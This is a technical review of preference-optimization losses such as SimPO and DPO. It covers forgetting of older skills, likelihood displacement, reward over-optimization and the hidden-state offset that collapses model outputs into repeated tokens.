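UltraFeedback focuses on helpfulness, so training on it does little to preserve a model's arithmetic. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems and then trained it on preference pairs about mathematics. GSM8K rose from 75.1% to 77.5% with SimPO and to 77.3% with DPO. ARC, which had risen in Meng and colleagues' runs, fell by 2.7 points with SimPO and 1.7 with DPO.

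The skills that decline tend to be those missing from the training data, with or without a reference model. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 got worse at mathematics and Gemma 2 did not, though both were trained on the same UltraFeedback prompts.

**Chat templates and answer formats.** Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers around each turn, and they may score lower on a test that omits or changes those markers. But the starting model is tested with the same mismatch, so the mismatch can explain a *fall* in the score only if preference training makes a model worse at handling unfamiliar formats.

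Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that something like this can happen. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the training sets of eight commonsense tests, after which it averaged 85.0% on those tests. They then trained it for chat, ending with preference training on UltraFeedback. Its average on the commonsense tests fell to 83.8% with DPO and to 70.5% with SimPO.

This is the widest gap between DPO and SimPO in any of these tests of older skills, but it looks less like lost knowledge when the scores are viewed test by test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the SimPO model's score fell from 74.2% to 33.6%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably gave many answers that the scorer couldn't use. BoolQ and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, account for three fifths of the total loss. R-DPO's scores also collapsed on these two tests, and it averaged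 70.4%, even though it uses a reference model.

Scoring rules can also make a model appear to lose capability when it hasn't. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured 62% accuracy on an extraction task in financial filings when answers had to match exactly, but 99% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer. Yuan's training objective included a reference model and a supervised term, and on another task the trained model lost 30 points that the scoring did not explain.

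The idea about mathematical pairs comes from a 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues. A correct and an incorrect solution may differ in a single digit, as in 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. If two 100-token solutions are identical until the last token, the first 99 tokens have the same probabilities in both, so they cancel out when the loss compares the solutions. The whole margin then comes from the last token.

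With the earlier example's $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, SimPO needs a gap of 0.5 nats per token to reach a margin of zero, which here means 50 nats on the final digit. The right digit would have to be about $5\times10^{21}$ times as probable as the wrong one. Until then, the pair keeps at least half its maximum weight. Under DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 27% of the maximum once the right digit's log-probability has risen by 10 nats relative to the wrong one's. Both losses can widen such a gap without making the correct solution more likely.

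This may matter for training on mathematics, but it is a poor explanation of the losses in Meng and colleagues' runs. In the Instruct setups, the model generated its five responses independently, so a pair will usually differ in far more than one token. This explanation also depends on there being many mathematical pairs, whereas the one based on training data depends on there being few.

### When the training data is mathematics

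Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reported a result that seems to contradict the 2024 pattern. Li built a software framework called OXRL to run 51 training methods on identical infrastructure, and used it for about 240 training runs. The main comparison covered eight methods on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. SimPO had the lowest GSM8K score among SFT and the preference methods at the three smaller sizes, but the highest at 7 billion:

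| Model size | Starting model (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, whereas most of the smaller runs trained all the weights. But LoRA made no difference to SimPO's score at 3 billion parameters, so it probably didn't cause the reversal.

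For these runs, Li made the preference pairs from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, so the table shows how well each method teaches a skill that the data covers. It can't show whether a model would keep that skill while being trained with SimPO on something else, so it doesn't measure the forgetting in Meng and colleagues' tests.

The evidence for SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters is also weak. SimPO led DPO by 2 points, and the sampling error on such a difference is about 1.4 points. A software bug also gave supposedly independent runs the same data order, so the two runs per method at this size amounted to one. Li fixed the bug and repeated runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where SimPO still came last, but did not repeat any at 7 billion.

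The lead also depends on the scoring rule. The table uses strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. Under flexible scoring, which looks for a number anywhere in the response, DPO scored 85.0% at 7 billion parameters, while SimPO scored 81.0%, barely above SFT's 80.3%. Li interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of well-formatted answers. But flexible scoring on this test normally takes the last number in the text, so the model may instead have given the right answer and then kept writing, causing a later number to be scored.

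Flexible scoring makes an even bigger difference at 3 billion parameters, where it raises the starting model's score from 10.7% to 62.9%. After training, the model scored 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO by the same measure. Each method therefore lowered the score by about 20 points on the kind of problem used in training, and the choice of method made little difference.

SimPO's poor results at small sizes may partly reflect its settings. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, although Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of at least 2. With Li's values, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses must differ by 5 nats per token before the margin reaches zero, ten times the gap required with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$. If the chosen response averages −0.8 nats per token, the rejected one would have to fall to −5.8, a typical token probability of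 0.3%, so in practice the weight on each pair hardly decreases during training.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, also found SimPO weak on small models, and the same doubt applies. They compared DPO, SimPO and their own method on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, training for five passes over the data. At 360 million parameters, SimPO's responses beat the starting model's in at most about 41% of comparisons, while DPO's best was 72%. On the smallest model, SimPO peaked at about 37% early in training and later fell to between 5% and 20%, while DPO never got above about 16%. All the methods could lose some accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and language understanding, including MMLU.

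Najafi and Fyshe tried $\beta$ values only up to 0.5, and the SimPO formula they print doesn't divide by response length. They acknowledge that SimPO's advantage over DPO may not hold for small models or with LoRA, which they used for their largest model. Neither their study nor Li's shows how a well-tuned SimPO compares with DPO on small models.

Li's results for other reference-free methods agree better with the 2024 tests. Li compared 20 preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters. ORPO had the highest GSM8K score, 53.9%, while CPO scored 51.4%, DPO 49.8% and SimPO 38.2%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO. As in Meng and colleagues' runs, the reference-free losses with a supervised term did at least as well as DPO.

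In Li's study, the closest thing to a test of forgetting is a set of three general benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun or blank in a sentence refers to. SimPO had the lowest average at both sizes tested, but it fell only 0.3 points below the starting model at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion. DPO lost 0.1 and 0.2 points. In all three tests the model chooses between given answers, and Meng and colleagues' SimPO models had also done well on ARC and HellaSwag while losing up to 18 points on GSM8K.

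## How can the average-likelihood reward rise without better answers?

SimPO rewards a high average log-probability, but its loss depends only on the gap between two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. In the earlier example, the two averages start at −0.8 and −1.0 nats per token. This table compares two ways of widening the gap to 3 nats, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$:

| | Chosen average | Rejected average | Loss | Typical probability of a chosen token |
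|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.8 | −1.0 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| Only the rejected response falls | −0.8 | −3.8 | 0.007 | 0.45 |
| Both responses fall | −3.0 | −6.0 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although the log-probability of the 100-token chosen response drops from −80 to −300 in the last one. That makes the model less likely to write it by a factor of more than $10^{95}$. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the loss does not depend on whether those are any good.

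A reference model doesn't rule this out. In the last row, DPO's margin with $\beta=0.1$ would be 54.5, and its loss would be practically zero. DPO's gradient would normally fade long before that, after a change of tens of nats, whereas SimPO's would take hundreds to fade on this pair. This difference comes mostly from how each method scales its scores, and length-normalized DPO with $\beta=2$ would need a similarly large change.

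### Why the chosen response becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even though training reduces the loss. This is common with and without a reference model. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, report that SimPO lowers the likelihood of both responses, and they propose a reshaped reward to limit the effect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports it for DPO. After Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for one pass over about 93,000 pairs of summaries, a significant portion of the chosen summaries had become much less likely.

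The cause is that both responses depend on the same weights. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small step of DPO training changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

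$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\left(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is positive and the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. It tends to be large when the responses share many tokens. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5. The chosen response then changes by $-1$ and the rejected one by $-4$, in units of $C$. The gap grows by 3, as the loss requires, but both responses become less likely.

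Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's gradient was larger, which produces this pattern. If the chosen response's gradient is larger, both responses can instead become more likely. That is a problem in safety training, where the goal may be to stop the model from writing the rejected response.

The same calculation for SimPO divides each gradient by the length of its response. The chosen response then becomes less likely only if

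$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle>\frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 150, the inner product must exceed 6 for SimPO to make the chosen response less likely. At 5, SimPO makes the chosen response more likely, while DPO makes it less likely. If the lengths are swapped, the threshold drops to about 2.7, and at 5 SimPO makes both responses less likely, as DPO does. Dividing by length can therefore prevent displacement on some pairs and cause it on others.

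The rejected response's score also has more room to move than the chosen one's. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so the chosen response in the table could gain at most 0.8 nats per token, whereas the rejected response can fall without limit. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Under DPO, the chosen responses first became more likely, as intended. As the rejected responses approached zero probability, the chosen ones started to fall too, and the probability moved to two responses that appeared in no preference pair.

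A response can gain probability even if the model isn't trained on it. In a three-response example from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowers the raw scores of A and B and leaves C's unchanged. C still becomes more probable because the probabilities must add up to one.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also shifts the likelihood of similar responses in other pairs, and suggested this as a possible cause of displacement. It can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training on a single pair.

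### When displacement does harm

In those single-pair experiments, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to prefer one token over another as the answer to a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely. They call displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

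They then tested a more realistic case by using DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a small ranking model picked the better one. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. Lowering the probability of the worse refusal had also lowered the probability of refusals in general.

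Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score to find the pairs that make chosen responses less likely. The score is $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. It has the same form as the condition on gradients. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits separating the two texts, a measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the fall.

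Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised term also prevented it, but the filtered data raised the refusal rate more. These experiments used DPO and a closely related method, both with a reference model, so they show that a reference model is not enough to prevent catastrophic displacement. They don't show whether SimPO would have done better or worse on the same prompts.

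### What dividing by length prevents

SimPO averages log-probability over tokens to prevent a different way of gaining reward. Suppose a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100 both average −1.0 nats per token, so their total log-probabilities are −200 and −100. If the loss used totals, the chosen response would start 100 nats behind, and training would have to make its tokens far more predictable to catch up. If the lengths were reversed, the chosen response would start 100 nats ahead and the pair would have almost no effect, as with CPO's preference term in the earlier example. Training on totals would therefore mostly teach the model to give long responses a high probability per token.

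Meng and colleagues found this pattern when they removed the division by length from SimPO. When the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, the trained model still gave it a lower average log-probability. The model wrote long, repetitive text. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in the Mistral-Base setup, below DPO's 15.1%, and from 32.1% to 19.1% in the Mistral-Instruct setup.

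They also measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability on held-out responses:

| Method | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| SimPO without division by length | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 0.34 |

SimPO's correlation was similar to that of the model before preference training. DPO's loss also uses total log-probabilities, but subtracting the reference model's cancels part of the effect of length.

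A weaker correlation doesn't always mean shorter answers. In the Mistral-Base setup, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's. CPO, like DPO, uses total rather than average likelihoods, and its answers on Arena-Hard, another chat test, were about 50% longer than SimPO's on average. But CPO's supervised term keeps the chosen responses likely, and Meng and colleagues report strong CPO scores on Arena-Hard, which doesn't penalize length.

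### What averaging still permits

An average can be raised by adding tokens that are easy to predict. Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer that averages −1.0 nats per token and then repeats a phrase for another 100 tokens. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model usually gives the next repetition a high probability, so these tokens might average −0.05. The average for the whole response is then

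$$\frac{100\times(-1.0)+100\times(-0.05)}{200}=-0.525$$

With $\beta=2$, the padding makes the answer worse but raises its reward from −2.0 to −1.05, a gain almost as large as a target margin of 1. A thousand repeated tokens would bring the average log-probability per token to about −0.14.

SimPO does not directly reward padding an answer with repetition when it trains on a fixed dataset. It calculates rewards only for the responses in the dataset, and the padded answer isn't one of them. Even when the model wrote the responses, as in Meng and colleagues' Instruct setups, a separate ranking model decided which were chosen, so padding could not get a response chosen by raising its average log-probability. Repetition could still emerge indirectly if what the model learns from the dataset also makes repetitive text more likely.

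The results without length division show such an indirect effect. Padding the answer lowers its total log-probability from −100 to −105, yet training on totals produced the long, repetitive text. Checking which responses a reward favours is therefore not enough to predict what a model will write after offline training.

The direct effect would matter if developers sampled responses from the model during training and used the average log-probability as the reward. Responses padded with repetition would then get a higher reward than unpadded ones, and each round of training would make them more common. DPO's reward would favor padding less at first, because the reference model also gives repeated tokens a high probability. If both models give those tokens the same probability, the tokens add nothing to DPO's log-ratio. This protection would weaken once the trained model became more repetitive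 than the reference model.

### What happens when the target margin grows

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base with different values of $\gamma$ to test whether a larger gap between the two responses leads to better answers. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs where the chosen response gets the higher reward. Accuracy kept rising with $\gamma$, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell.

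Raising the margin $\gamma$ from zero to its tuned value of 1.6 increased the win rate from 16.8% to 21.5%. In the Mistral-Instruct setup, the tuned value was only 0.3, and setting it to zero reduced the win rate slightly, from 32.1% to 30.9%. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and Meng and colleagues warn that this can eventually make the model degenerate. Ranking accuracy can't detect this, because it measures which response ranks higher, not how unlikely both have become. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) adds that $\gamma$ can drive a model towards extreme confidence whether or not its answers are true.

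Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 again rose and then fell as $\gamma$ increased, and the best value depended on the model. Larger margins also made the responses longer, even though the reward divides the log-likelihood by length.

A wider gap between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses can hurt under other losses too. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. A reward model compared their answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best models were often in the middle of the range for both the likelihood of chosen responses and the size of the gap.

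Making the chosen responses somewhat less likely led to more varied text and, up to a point, better answers. Models that kept them more likely did better on two tests of factual recall, so displacement may do harm that a chat test doesn't measure. Shi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign to monitor during training. With DPO and IPO, the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens first became more even and later more concentrated, and this reversal often happened around when answers started to get worse.

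### The same pattern with a reference model

The broadest evidence on this rise and fall comes from a study of losses that keep the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ each. This version of SLiC includes the reference model, unlike the SLiC-HF loss in Meng and colleagues' comparison. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

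As KL divergence grew, win rates generally rose to a peak and then fell. In the runs with the loosest constraint, the best result came after only a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse while the divergence kept increasing. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model deteriorated less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all.

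For DPO and SLiC, neither ranking accuracy nor loss correlated much with win rate. For IPO, accuracy correlated weakly with win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. So a developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss could easily have picked one from after the win rate had peaked.

Earlier work had found a similar curve in standard RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a second, imperfect one to imitate it. Optimizing too hard for the imitation can lower the score from the original. Their formula for reinforcement learning, with $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, is

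$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With $b$ positive, quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and declines beyond it. Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

They also found that some fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is normal. Their starting model had learned to imitate the chosen summaries. If it matched their distribution exactly, any change to the model's distribution would lower the summaries' average log-probability, because the average fall equals a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Win rates rose as the chosen summaries became less likely, and dropped only once their likelihood fell too far. Displacement by itself is therefore a poor warning sign, at least when the model starts from SFT on the chosen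 responses.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the finite set of preference pairs, which many different models can fit equally well. Suppose one rater prefers summary A to summary B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives both the same probability. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the trained model also gives A and B equal probability. That includes a model that writes each of them 50% of the time, and also one that writes each of them 0.5% of the time and a summary nobody has rated the other 99%. The reference model determines the ratio of A to B but doesn't limit the probability of the third summary.

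## Why does generation sometimes collapse into repeated or incoherent text?

In the worst runs, the preferred and rejected responses both become less probable, and the probability they lose shifts to text that makes no sense. Meng and colleagues warn users of their SimPO code that a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the highest they recommend, can make a model produce incoherent sentences or completely repetitive text, but they don't explain why.

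*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) examines how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others, and suggests this as a reason why fine-tuned models may keep repeating simple phrases. It also describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of rejected responses moves probability towards whatever the model already rated most likely. This effect could explain why a model gets stuck on a common phrase, but it doesn't fit the collapses in the *ECHO* paper, where Li and colleagues found that models filled their answers with "textt" and other tokens that the original model had ranked far down its vocabulary.

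### Good rankings, broken text

Li and colleagues trained mainly with a per-token ranking loss. It scores each response by its average log-probability $s(y)$, uses no reference model and can rank whole lists. For $K$ responses ordered from the best, $y^{(1)}$, to the worst, $y^{(K)}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\beta s(y^{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\beta s(y^{(j)})}}$$

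Each term in the loss compares one response with all those ranked below it. With two responses, the loss is SimPO's without the target margin. The usual $\beta$ was 0.12, about a twentieth of SimPO's, and much of what follows depends on that choice.

The main experiment used Llama-2 7B and 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. After 504 steps, or three passes over the data, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 lists that were not in the training data. But 96% of the samples it wrote were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated "textt". On the rejected responses, 89% of the probability that other tokens lost had moved to that one token. Two more runs with different random seeds ended on the same token.

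Li and colleagues repeated the training on other models, bringing the total to 17, mostly with no training beyond pretraining and ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the usual training budget. Twelve of these ended up repeating a single token, while Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Of the three that didn't collapse, only Llama 3.2 3B was trained for the full six times the usual budget. Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini were trained for at most three times the budget, and 39% of Phi-3 Mini's samples already repeated "speed".

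On the driving data, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly levelled off at 93% to 97% within 300 to 500 steps whether or not the model's text collapsed, so ranking accuracy did not reveal the collapse. Most of these runs used LoRA, but training all of Llama-2's weights led to the same result. Li and colleagues had predicted from two earlier runs that the collapse would start between steps 200 and 300, and it started at step 250.

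### A shift that both responses share

Before it predicts a token, a language model turns everything it has read into a vector of a few thousand numbers, the final hidden state $h$. The output layer has a vector $w_v$ of the same size for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The product $w_v\cdot h$ is that token's logit, and the logits determine the probabilities:

$$\log\pi(v)=w_v\cdot h-\log\sum_u e^{w_u\cdot h}$$

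A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Li and colleagues ran the same responses through a model before and after training and recorded how the hidden state changed at each position. They call the average change the common-mode offset, $b$, and found that it was nearly the same across responses. They calculated the offset for each of 900 rejected responses and measured its cosine with the overall mean, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The median cosine was above 0.97 in all six runs they measured. The cosine between the offsets for chosen and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

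At every position, the offset adds $w_v\cdot b$ to the logit of token $v$. Suppose a junk token starts 25 nats behind the model's top token, and the offset adds 40 to its logit and nothing to the others. The junk token is now 15 nats ahead. Since probabilities must add up to one, the log-probability of every other token falls by about 15 nats. In the earlier example, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses would fall from −0.8 and −1.0 to −15.8 and −16.0. The gap between them is still 0.2, so SimPO's loss is still 1.04, although the model can no longer write either response.

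Real offsets behave much like this one. When Li and colleagues added the offsets from four collapsed runs to the original models, the scores of both responses fell by 15 to 65 nats per token, while the gap between them changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on an average list.

This explains why training tolerates a large offset, but not why one develops. It develops partly because both responses depend on the same weights, which Yuan and colleagues gave as the cause of likelihood displacement. Supervised training on the chosen driving responses, with no ranking, produced an offset about 60% as long as the collapsed model's, though it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. Shared shifts therefore seem to be an ordinary by-product of fine-tuning. The ranking loss also rewards anything that makes rejected responses less likely, and raising one junk token's logit does this at every position.

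That bonus should hurt the chosen response just as much, but changes specific to each position partly made up for it. In the main driving run, the offset alone would have lowered the chosen response's score by 65 nats per token, while the full training lowered it by only 21. One plausible reading is that the offset lowered all the scores and the position-specific changes then raised the chosen response's score, which widened the gap.

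In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found that training Llama-2 7B with DPO on two public preference datasets shifted its final hidden state in nearly the same direction for most held-out prompts. The cosine between each prompt's shift and the average shift was mostly in the high 0.9s. They interpret this shared shift as the direction of the preference itself and conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves without changing what it believes. They also pushed the original model's hidden states along a preference direction, defined as the difference between the output vectors of preferred and rejected tokens. Ratings improved up to a moderate distance, beyond which the responses drifted from their original meaning.

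Li and colleagues' measurements fit the shared shift but not that interpretation. They calculated the direction in which moving the hidden state would most increase the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The offset was almost at right angles to this direction, with a cosine of 0.07 in their DPO run and at most 0.16 in the collapsed runs. The two teams defined the preference direction differently and trained on different data, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

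### When one token takes over

Whether an offset does visible damage depends on a comparison between two numbers at each position. The base gap $m$ is the lead, in nats, that the original model gave its own top token over the token that might take over. The gain $g$ is how much the offset raises the second token's logit relative to the first. Li and colleagues call the ratio the dose:

$$D=\frac{g}{m}$$

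Adding only the offset to the original model makes the new token the most probable once $D$ exceeds 1. In the example above, a gain of 40 against a gap of 25 gives a dose of 1.6. Real gaps were typically between 17 and 39 nats, so the original models typically gave their top token at least 20 million times the probability of the token that later displaced it.

A large dose was necessary for a takeover in the untreated training runs but didn't guarantee one. Across 510 snapshots, no token with a median dose below 1 ranked first at a majority of the rejected positions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the median dose for "e" reached 2.75, yet "e" ranked first at only 29% of positions and the model still wrote fluently. The position-specific changes presumably counteracted the dose. In the models that collapsed, the dominant token typically went from ranking first at under 10% of positions to a majority within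 100 to 300 steps.

The bonus $w_v\cdot b$ also depends on the length of the token's output vector, which helps explain why models collapse onto strange tokens. In 13 of the models, the longest vector belongs to a rare token that training had hardly touched. Most of the dominant tokens in the LoRA runs on driving data never occur in WikiText-103, a collection of 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. But models don't only collapse onto rare tokens. On UltraFeedback, Llama-2 collapsed onto "Conf", an ordinary word fragment.

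### Four tests of the cause

An offset that appears alongside a collapse could be a symptom of it. Li and colleagues tested this by keeping, hiding, adding and removing the offset.

They first split the change in a collapsed model's hidden states into the offset and the position-specific remainder, and added each separately to the original model. Adding the offset made the dominant token the most likely at nearly every rejected position, more often than in the fully trained model, while adding the remainder rarely did.

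They then retrained Llama-2, subtracting the offset from the hidden states when calculating the scores of rejected responses, so that a bonus for one token could no longer lower those scores. An offset almost as long as before still developed, but it no longer strongly favoured any token, and the model's output did not collapse.

Adding the trained offset to an original, healthy model during generation made the dominant token take over on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect. Removing the part of the offset that pointed at the dominant token only made the model collapse onto a different token, so the direction of the shift matters more than the particular token.

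Finally, they subtracted the offset's bonuses from the logits of a model that had already collapsed:

| Subtracted while the model writes | Degenerate samples (%) | Chosen response, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −13.4 |
| The dominant token's bonus only | 22 | −8.7 |
| Half of every token's bonus | 0 | −4.7 |
| All of every token's bonus | 7 | −5.3 |

Removing the offset made the model write normal text again but recovered no benefit from the training. The model still did not use the answer format of the training data, which it had never learned.

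Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes collapse onto a single token. The evidence is weaker that it causes other kinds of broken text, which appear in the SimPO runs.

### How far each loss separates the two responses

The per-token loss collapsed so readily, according to Li and colleagues, because training with it keeps widening the gap between responses for so long. At a margin of 5, a pair's gradient weight is down to 0.7% of its maximum, and they treat this as the point where training on the pair effectively stops. Setting SimPO's margin equal to 5 and solving for the gap per token gives the stopping margin, which the paper calls the loss's demand ($\gamma$ is zero for the per-token loss):

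$$\Delta_{\text{stop}}=\frac{5}{\beta}+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

DPO uses total log-probabilities, so its stopping margin shrinks with the length of the response:

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}}=\frac{5}{\beta|y|}$$

The UltraFeedback pairs in these experiments average 182 tokens per response. The last column gives the same margin as a ratio of typical token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses:

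| Loss | Setting | Stopping margin, nats per token | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | $\beta=0.12$ | 42 | about $10^{18}$ |
| SimPO | $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=1$ | 2.4 | 11 |
| DPO | $\beta=0.1$ | 0.3 | 1.3 |

DPO's figure is a change from the reference model's ratio, while the other two are the trained model's own ratios. The typical base gap on these data was 17.5 nats, so only the per-token loss requires more separation than is needed to overturn the original model's top choice. When Li and colleagues varied $\beta$, the per-token runs reached a dose above 1 only when the stopping margin exceeded the base gap.

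The OXRL comparison used a small $\beta$, which gave its SimPO runs a stopping margin of 55 nats. This is larger than the margin in the setting where Llama-2's output collapsed here.

Li and colleagues also added a reference model to the per-token loss, keeping $\beta$ at 0.12, but this made almost no difference. The dose was 1.91 with the reference model and 1.92 without it, and 99% of samples were degenerate in both cases. With three times the budget, the dose rose to 4.53. On the driving data, the version with a reference model collapsed onto "textt" at the usual budget and onto a rare Cyrillic token at three times the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO is safe because of its low stopping margin rather than its reference model.

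The first half of the conclusion is less certain than the second. Another set of DPO runs used a lower $\beta$ of 0.0003, which raises the stopping margin to about 92 nats. If the stopping margin were all that mattered, those runs should have collapsed like the per-token ones, but no DPO run reached a dose above 1. Summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them may protect the model in some further way. All the summed runs also had a reference model, so summing and the reference model may work only in combination.

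### SimPO and DPO from different starting points

SimPO's stopping margin lies between the other two, and so do most of its results. In this table, the usual budget is three passes over about 15,700 UltraFeedback pairs. The win rate is the share of 300 held-out prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's. Samples count as degenerate if they repeat themselves or are nearly empty.

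| Loss and weights trained | Starting model | Budget | Dose | Degenerate (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, LoRA | Llama-2 7B | usual | 0.08 | 3 | 68 |
| DPO, LoRA | Llama-2 7B | triple | 0.12 | 1 | 66 |
| SimPO, LoRA | Llama-2 7B | usual | 0.29 | 0.7 | 7 |
| SimPO, LoRA | Llama-2 7B | triple | 0.53 | 28 | 6 |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama-2 7B | usual | 0.33 | 0.7 | 10 |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama-2 7B | triple | 1.29 | 80 | 7 |
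| SimPO, all weights | Llama-3.1 8B | usual | 0.52 | 30 | 13 |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama-3.1 8B | triple | 1.30 | 86 | 3 |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama-3 8B after SFT | usual | 0.15 | 1.3 | 63 |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama-3 8B after SFT | triple | 0.19 | 0 | 34 |

At the usual budget, SimPO made base Llama-2 write strings of unrelated words. The model did not collapse onto one token, so a check for repetition would have missed the problem. The reward model preferred the untrained model's response more than nine times in ten. DPO won about two thirds of comparisons from the same starting model, so the missing SFT stage can't fully explain SimPO's failure.

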